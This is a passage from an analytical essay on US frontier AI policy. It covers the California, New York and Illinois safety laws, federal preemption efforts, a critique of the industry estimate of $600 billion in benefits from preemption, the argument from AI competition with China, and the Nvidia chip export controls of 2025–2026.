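New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The original bill covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, but only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced much of the bill's text with language from SB 53, including its revenue threshold.

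The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps or adds some stricter terms. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, a large developer must file a statement naming its major owners and pay a share of the office's costs. This is close to registration but not licensing, because the office doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

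Illinois went further in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Otherwise the law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

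| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governor signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
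| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, said in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could do everything it promised and still release something risky. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, worried that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

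Both criticisms are fair, and neither is easy to answer while no standard exists. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 addressed the auditors themselves in 2026. According to Keith, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House had opposed, told a panel in December that lawmakers in his state were considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

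OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, though OpenAI had fought SB 1047. OpenAI still preferred federal rules, but one of its representatives told an Illinois Senate committee that the three states could help create a "de facto national direction of travel". Only five state senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill, and the Illinois House passed it unanimously.

OpenAI's change of position probably reflects a change in what states were asking for. SB 53's opening section acknowledges that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. A law requiring all of them to do so adds little burden for these companies and prevents a competitor from doing less. States enacted the version that the biggest companies could accept, which is some evidence that industry influenced the content of the laws. It doesn't show that lobbying changed the governors'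 minds, since Hochul and Newsom could have arrived independently at the reasons they gave for wanting narrower bills.

### The ten-year moratorium

The first federal attempt to stop state AI laws came before any of these three governors had signed one. In May 2025 the House was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Energy and Commerce Committee had added to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main tax and spending bill. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that the pause would give Congress time to develop a single national framework. But the moratorium didn't include a framework, and if Congress had failed to agree on one, there might have been no rules for ten years.

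A budget bill helped the moratorium's supporters because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but its provisions have to concern federal money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore linked his version to BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, raised concerns, and Cruz then tied enforcement more closely to the funding. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, argued that his rewrite still amounted to a blanket ban. The bill added $500 million to BEAD, but the group thought a state that kept regulating AI might risk its share of the whole program.

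The moratorium on state AI laws failed because of opposition from Republicans. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. She said it could let large technology companies keep exploiting children, creators and conservatives. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it.

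The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Hung (2026) describes the vote as "a clear rejection" of federal efforts to impose a moratorium, but also sees persistent pressure to centralize power over AI. The Institute for Law & AI later observed that many Republicans, and one or two influential Democrats, still wanted preemption. It thought any new moratorium would probably need to come with substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance of passing.

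The vote was not an endorsement of frontier AI regulation, since Blackburn's objections concerned children and artists, and a senator could share them without having any view on biological weapons or stolen model weights. The vote is evidence against party identity as an explanation, because Republicans who backed Trump's bill helped defeat one of its AI provisions. It also shows that a divided Congress protects state laws from federal interference for much the same reasons that it fails to pass safety laws of its own.

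### Order 14365 and the funding condition

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, hoping to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. They included Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (S&P Global, 2025). Three House Republicans, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, considered it federal overreach (Reason, 2025). The White House had also drafted an executive order but held it back after Republican lawmakers complained that it violated the spirit of federalism.

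The defense bill passed without preempting state AI laws, and Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant State ones", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the federal broadband money left after states have paid for building networks.

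An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. Within days, Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

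Under the funding condition, by contrast, a state can keep its law but lose the money. The word "onerous" gives officials wide discretion over which states lose funding, and that may discourage legislators who cannot tell in advance whether their bill would count as onerous.

Pressure of this kind can work without a court victory. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, aimed mainly at discrimination by algorithms. The Justice Department and xAI, Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mostly on notices to the people affected. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado businesses had their own objections to the original law, so the change can't be attributed to federal pressure alone.

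### The March framework and the FTC statement

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that again sought a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to preempt state laws but had no legal force. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), was more welcoming, saying the framework underscored the urgency of American leadership. But he added that an overly restrictive approach might "invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

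On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement interpreting existing law. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Courts sometimes find implied preemption, for example where a company cannot obey both state and federal law. But a policy statement only announces how an agency reads the law, and this one was still a proposal. EPIC argued in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

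The FTC's theory looks particularly weak against the frontier laws. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that they could conflict with. The FTC's main power in this area is its ban on deceptive business practices, and SB 53 also forbids misleading statements, so a company could easily obey both.

By 29 November 2026, neither the FTC's theory nor the Justice Department's task force had produced a court ruling, and Congress had passed no preemption statute. California's law took effect three weeks after Trump signed Order 14365. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and signed its amendments a week after the White House framework. Pritzker signed SB 315 five days after the FTC vote. Federal pressure evidently didn't deter Democratic governors who already wanted these laws. It had more effect in Utah, where the White House was lobbying its own party and Fiefia withdrew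 his bill.

### The case for one national rulebook

Supporters of preemption have a serious economic argument. AI companies sell across state lines, and learning what a law requires costs about the same for a company with ten employees as for one with ten thousand. If each state defines AI differently, a small firm may decide that some states aren't worth serving. At the December panel, Schruers gave the example of some online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while also restricting the personal information they would use to do it.

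Crenshaw, also of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection by the Common Sense Institute that Colorado's original law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. Another objection is that state laws could be undemocratic. If companies follow the rules of Illinois, California and New York everywhere, those three legislatures will have set national policy for voters elsewhere who didn't elect them. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the US population but 40% of its AI market.

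Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) asked for a milder measure than the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025. It supported preempting certain state AI laws for a limited period while Congress worked out a national framework. This answers some of the objections to the moratorium, but the pause could become a long one if Congress failed to agree.

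AI investment has also become important to the whole economy. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of that year, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. An official who feared a recession would have good reason to be careful with an industry of that size.

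Furman's figure covers ordinary computers and software as well as AI. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and imports subtract from GDP, so the net contribution to growth was smaller. Without the AI boom, some of the money and electricity would have gone to other uses. The figure also doesn't estimate how much less companies would invest under a law like SB 53. They made these investments without federal preemption, while legislators in every state were introducing AI bills.

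### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google according to CFO Dive, has estimated how much preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal budget. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated a benefit of up to $269 billion over a decade in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published in May while the House moratorium was before Congress. In November, when Congress was considering the defense bill, CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) raised the figure to about $600 billion.

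| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |
| AI's assumed effect on the economy | 0.4 points of growth a year | 1.5% higher GDP by 2035 |

The second estimate uses a more cautious forecast of AI's effect on growth than the May estimate did. It is still higher, mainly because Wagener corrected the May method by carrying each year's gain over into the next. The extra output now totals about $3.2 trillion over ten years, up from $1.2 trillion.

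Nearly all of the $600 billion is tax revenue. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) forecasts that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Arnon works for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Wagener added this gain gradually to the Congressional Budget Office's forecast for the economy, reaching $659 billion of extra output in 2035. He then assumed the government would collect 17.3% of this in taxes, its historical average share of GDP. This gives $114 billion in 2035 and $561 billion over the decade.

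His table makes the wrong comparison. It labels the economy without AI's gains as the baseline and the economy with all of those gains as GDP "With Federal Preemption", which treats AI as adding nothing to the economy unless Congress overrides state laws. Arnon's forecast compares a future with AI to one without it, using the share of work that AI can do, the savings from using it, and the speed at which people adopted earlier technologies such as personal computers. Arnon's model doesn't include state law or preemption, and some workers in his 2024 data were already using AI without a federal preemption statute.

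Wagener makes a more modest claim, that without preemption adoption would "likely slow significantly", pushing most of the domestic benefits further into the future. Some slowing is plausible, but estimating its cost would require forecasting adoption with and without state laws and counting only the difference, which he doesn't do.

In the section of his estimate on contracts, Wagener assumes that uniform national rules would raise AI adoption by 20%. If that were true across the economy, and the gains rose in proportion to adoption, the country would get five-sixths of AI's benefits without preemption. Preemption would then add about $94 billion in tax revenue over ten years, not $561 billion. This calculation is rough, and Wagener offers no evidence for the 20%.

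Arnon also made a "very preliminary" estimate that AI as a whole would reduce federal deficits by $400 billion between 2026 and 2035. Concord Coalition's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the group's director, Kent Smetters, gave the same figure. Deficits and tax revenue are not quite the same measure, but CCIA's estimate for preemption alone is higher than this estimate for all of AI, which comes from the same source as CCIA's growth forecast.

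Part of the gap may come from timing. Wagener spreads the 1.5% gain evenly, at about 0.15 points a year from 2026, whereas Arnon expects AI to add only 0.09 points to growth in 2027 and about 0.2 points at its peak in the early 2030s. Wagener therefore projects more revenue in the early years.

The tax rate is uncertain too, because the government may collect a smaller share of income if AI shifts it from wages to profits. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) describes a model by Yale researchers in which slow AI growth hardly changes federal revenue in 2030, while rapid growth raises it by $216 billion, even with a falling share of income going to workers. CCIA's figure for 2030 is only $47 billion, so its total for AI's effect on revenue is well within the range of serious forecasts, but CCIA lacks a reason to attribute the whole amount to preemption.

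The $39 billion in cheaper contracts depends on other assumptions. Wagener applies a 3% saving to the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government spends on professional services over a decade. The 3% comes from multiplying the 15% productivity gain from AI tools, a figure from CCIA's own research, by the 20% rise in adoption. This is correct only if 20 more workers in every hundred start using AI. A 20% rise from the adoption rate that Arnon cites for late 2024, about 26% of workers, would add only five in every hundred and save around $10 billion. Professional firms probably use AI more than average, so the saving may be larger. Wagener also assumes that competition would force contractors to pass on all their savings to the government.

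### How much could come from frontier laws

As evidence of a patchwork, CCIA counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The count comes from a list last updated on 10 July 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes SB 53 as the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers. The 131 laws therefore include none of the three such laws that states later enacted, and the estimate cannot be used to determine what those three cost.

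Wagener's reasons for expecting state laws to slow adoption also apply poorly to the frontier laws. He worries about vendors building different features for each state, renegotiating contracts, and facing private lawsuits. None of the frontier laws requires a hospital or an accounting firm to do anything before using AI. SB 53 lets a developer publish its safety report on the day it releases a model, so the report need not delay the release, and a document the developer already publishes can serve as the report. Only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties under the California and Illinois laws, and New York's law expressly creates no private right to sue over violations.

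The states' requirements overlap enough that one set of documents could satisfy most of them. Where they differ, a company can follow the stricter rule, such as New York's 72-hour deadline. The revenue threshold also exempts small firms, whose compliance costs are the strongest point against having different laws in each state.

A reasonable estimate of the frontier laws' share of the $600 billion is therefore close to zero. Costs could still grow. New York's office can demand more information, Illinois audits may be expensive, and a future law might make developers wait for approval, which could delay the productivity gains that Arnon forecasts. These risks are reasons to oppose particular burdens, or to offer national duties in exchange for preemption, as the FRONTIER Act does. They don't explain why an administration concerned with growth would object to safety plans and incident reports,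 the main requirements of Fiefia's bill. Its officials may have feared that cheap laws would lead to expensive ones, or opposed state regulation of AI on principle. Either way, the measurable economic cost of the frontier laws was too small to justify overriding them.

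## Chip exports and the argument from competition with China

Rules like California's are cheap, so their cost to the economy explains little of the opposition to them. Opponents also argue that safety rules would help China. Vice President Vance used a version of this argument in Paris. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security. Senator Ted Cruz said that May that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Opponents of a draft executive order on frontier models used the argument again in May 2026.

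The law professor Gilad Abiri collects many such statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The argument behind them is roughly that the country that leads in AI will be the most powerful, that China is close behind the United States, and that safety rules endanger American security by slowing American companies down. Abiri points out that the conclusion holds only if the lead lasts long enough to be worth protecting and the security it brings outweighs the damage that unregulated models could do in the meantime. Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI, and asked for safeguards in the same speech.

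### The value of a lead

The people who value a lead most highly expect AI to take over AI research. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the dominance doctrine and trace it through the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. On this view, once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the leader's progress speeds up and the gap widens by itself. The leader then uses its better systems to design weapons and defenses, perhaps including missile defenses good enough to make an enemy's nuclear weapons useless. Eventually it can disarm everyone else while suffering little harm itself. A lead of a few months could therefore be decisive, and almost no delay would be acceptable.

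Nobody has seen this happen. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the growing role of coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of it. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent, and others who expect spies to copy any advantage before it matters.

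The claim that better AI helps a country's economy, armed forces and intelligence services is more modest and much easier to believe. Under that claim, AI is one source of power among several, and a country can reasonably give up a little of one source in return for fewer disasters.

### The size of the gap

Abiri cites figures that show the gap between American and Chinese models closing quickly. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

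These numbers are old, and they probably exaggerate how far China had caught up. When two models score near the top of an exam, the exam can't show which is better, and Arena voters judge whether they like an answer, not whether the model could break into a computer network. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War* (2026) cites a more recent estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about three to six months behind its American equivalent in April 2026. This figure is rough and comes from a secondary source, but because it is in months, readers can compare it with the delay a rule would cause.

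America's lead over China was much larger in resources than in models. Abiri reports that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 against China's $9.3 billion. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model after reportedly spending $6 million on training, while American competitors had spent roughly $100 million. DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher.

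Abiri concludes that leads in AI don't last, so a government that gives up safety for speed gains a few months' advantage and takes on permanent risks. This is convincing if progress continues at a similar pace for everyone, but less so if AI research is automated, because a few months might then matter more than they ever have. The small size of the lead therefore can't settle the dispute, since one side takes it as proof that the lead is worth little and the other as proof that it could easily be lost.

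### The cost of safety rules

How much a rule slows a company depends on what the rule requires. California's SB 53 does not have to delay a model's release, and Trump's June 2026 order provides for at most 30 days of early government access. Neither would eliminate a lead of three to six months.

Abiri offers drug regulation as an example of an approval process that became faster when Congress designed it well. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms. But an AI review that took almost ten months would still last longer than the estimated American lead over China, if the estimate is right.

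Some of Abiri's other examples are weak too. Financial firms that tested products in a British regulator's "sandbox" got authorization 40% faster than usual, and those that completed the tests successfully attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But these firms may have been better to begin with. IBM reported that new data standards cut processing times by more than half, but the standards were part of the company's own program, not a legal duty. Abiri accepts that bad rules do harm, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank banking law cost banks over $50 billion a year.

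China's own rules are better evidence, because Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American companies while facing regulatory delays themselves. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, argued in January 2025 that Biden's order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same, and said it obviously would not. By then, China's binding rules on generative AI had been in force for well over a year. They require security assessments before release. Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot waited roughly six months for its assessment, although most leading Chinese models later got through in weeks. Much of what Chinese regulators check is political content, so the rules don't prove that Beijing takes frontier risks seriously.

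Some safety rules would also help the United States keep its lead. Hackers stole internal details of OpenAI's technology in 2023, and a thief who copied a model's weights could erase a several-month lead in a day. Anyone who believes the lead decides national power has a strong reason to require developers to protect their weights, even if that slows them slightly.

### China's aims

The argument also assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before the United States does. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign of this, and they find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

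Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. The companies have a stake in this idea, which is a good reason to check it but doesn't make it false.

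China does compete in AI in a broader sense. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips and foundational software. Alibaba's chief executive has said the company's main objective is now artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. But China's economic strategy looks different from America's. BCG (2026) finds that the two countries' AI strategies have diverged as each tries to depend less on the other, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as quietly building a position in the layers beneath chips, cloud computing and models.

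The Chinese government deliberates in private, so outsiders have to infer its aims from speeches and published rules, which would reveal little about a secret program. Judging by public evidence, China is competing hard for useful AI but has not committed itself to reaching superintelligence first. If so, a short delay would lose the United States some sales and prestige, a much smaller loss than the dominance doctrine predicts.

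### The dangers of racing and of falling behind

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing is dangerous even for a country that might win. Fear of losing could lead governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, or to attack a rival before AI made it unbeatable. It could also turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war. They consider losing control of AI an even worse danger. Racing leaves less time for safety research, makes the United States and China less willing to share what they learn, and rewards whoever takes the least care. If American officials keep announcing a race, China may feel compelled to join one.

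Abiri adds that developing AI quickly gives an enemy the same dangerous abilities a few months later. If American models become able to help design a biological weapon before anyone has required safeguards, foreign models will gain the same ability and make it available to their users. The paper's title refers to the result, in which each country cites the other's lack of rules as a reason to have none.

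The best reply to the critics is that the technology is dangerous, but the country that is ahead is best able to be careful. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by spending extra months on safety at the critical moment, and then offer China an agreement from a position of strength. A country that is level or behind can't do that. American rules don't bind Chinese developers, so if the United States stopped alone, the most capable models would eventually come from outside its jurisdiction. The critics have no complete answer to this. Rendall and colleagues themselves say that a key question about any international limit is whether anyone could verify it.

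They do answer Aschenbrenner on other points. His plan depends on China accepting American terms without attacking first, and on the American government caring about safety once it has won. They doubt that Trump's government would. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help a dictator in the United States.

Aschenbrenner's argument also gives opponents of regulation less support than they need. A government that intends to use its lead to work on safety needs tests and incident reports to know when the dangerous moment has arrived, and some power to make companies wait when it does. Fear of losing the lead is therefore a good reason for chip controls and secure weights, but not for leaving developers without oversight.

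### Talks with Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have kept talking about AI despite their rivalry. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

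This is evidence against the view that China would never cooperate, but it is not strong evidence for cooperation on safety, since neither government agreed to limit what its companies build. No country gains when a rival loses control of its weapons or its AI, and there is a precedent for sharing safety methods without agreeing to such limits. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization.

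Summits can also weaken security measures, because a president who bargains over chips may soften controls on them to protect a trade deal. Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, Zhang (2026), writing for the University of Technology Sydney, expected chips and AI models to be among the most important subjects of the bargaining.

### The H200 licenses

Chip exports are a test of how much rivalry with China weighs against other motives. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The decision followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump, according to Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department then approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy the chips or assemble servers with them. A New York Times investigation found that some of these companies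 had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

One can defend the sale as a way to compete with China. If Chinese developers can buy American chips, they have less reason to buy Chinese ones, and China's chipmakers earn less. Nvidia had made a similar argument in January 2025 against Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted chip sales to much of the world. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the company saying that America wins partly "by sharing our technologies with the world". The argument has some support, since Chinese firms responded to earlier controls by stockpiling chips and speeding up their own designs.

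In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire gives the main reason for doubt. He thinks a country's total computing power matters most, and that depends on both the number and the quality of its chips. Imported H200s would add to whatever China makes itself. The defense also applies equally well to Blackwell, the next generation of Nvidia chips, which Trump has repeatedly said China should not have.

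Trump's decision to allow one chip and refuse the other fits mixed motives, since he would have refused both if he had cared only about staying ahead of China and allowed both if he had cared only about sales. Huang lobbied for months and got the permission he wanted, which is consistent with industry influence but doesn't show what Trump would have done without him. In the same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. If both decisions were meant to keep America ahead, they are hard to reconcile, because hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would help Chinese developers far more than a safety report in California would hinder American ones.

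The number of chips China received is less clear than headlines suggest. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the Commerce Department's licensing records. They show that the department approved exports of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The total included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which are both now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. "We are arming China by selling these chips," said Michael McCaul, the committee's former chairman.

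But none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China, which could mean that some chips left during the summer or that Nvidia gave up before delivering any. The released records stop too early to show which. Nvidia also told investors to expect no revenue from China, yet it made $2.4 billion in the region in the three months to October. Eastland explains in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this money came from less advanced chips. None of this shows how many H200s reached China after 11 May. The licenses are still good evidence of motive because they record what officials were willing to allow.

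### Megaspeed and slow enforcement

A ban also needs enforcement. Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, supplied computing power to Chinese customers from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and American officials suspected it of also diverting chips into China. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later.

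The New York Times gave a less flattering account, which Lau and colleagues summarize. Commerce's agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce replied that it had followed proper procedure. *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has demanded to know why Commerce did not act on a classified warning about Megaspeed. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Commerce had been late.

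On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Nvidia had by then been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months. The listing came 25 days after the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November after Trump and Vance pressed its directors.

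The reason for the delay is disputed. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, but have not established that the holdings did. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said that he understood both sides. If Trump was right, Lutnick delayed a security measure to protect a trade truce, even though competition with China would seem to be a reason to adopt it.

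### The November rule

On 16 November, the day Trump left to meet Xi for the third time that year, Commerce issued a rule to limit how Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives companies based in China, or in other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power in export law. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the chips Commerce had approved for China by May were about as powerful as an H200, their total computing power was more than a thousand times that limit.

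The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data center that later starts renting them to Chinese companies will need permission, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, and operators that already do so have 90 days to get a license. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, with an exception for some American companies. Officials will review applications case by case rather than impose a ban, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). How much the rule restricts will therefore depend on official discretion, as it did with the H200 licenses.

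*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes Commerce as "scrambling" to show that it was cracking down. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its content. Lawyers had been waiting for such a rule, the House had already passed a bill on remote access, and according to the text, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Other parts of the government had evidently taken over some of Commerce's policy.

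The same rule removed the export controls that Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had put on the weights of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Those controls bore directly on frontier AI security, but removing them changed little in practice, because Commerce had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's rule, and it can still send a developer a private letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. Still, in rewriting the controls to keep AI from China, officials tightened the ones on chips and dropped the ones written for the models themselves.

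### The chip bills

Congress wants to go further through the annual defense bill for 2027. China was already a main theme of the House and Senate versions in August, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November, lawmakers moved to add several chip bills to the final text, and three of those bills survived the negotiations.

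| Bill | What it would do | Change during negotiations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips | Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban; Eastland, three days later, one of at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Make Commerce require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | None reported |
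| MATCH Act | Restrict the chipmaking tools that foreign firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron sell to China, after a period of talks with allies | Firms would need permission to service restricted tools in China, where an earlier version banned it |

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding the three measures to the defense bill, according to people who described the private talks to Eastland. A day later the bill's final text was still unpublished and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the measures will probably become law.

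The AI OVERWATCH Act may change less than its supporters suggest. Its ban covers chips that Trump already refuses to let China buy and, as Eastland describes it, would not cover the H200. While in force, the ban would stop Trump or a successor from allowing Blackwell sales to China. Other Senate proposals would have let Congress review licenses for sales to China, which might have affected the H200 decision more.

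### Why chips found a route through Congress

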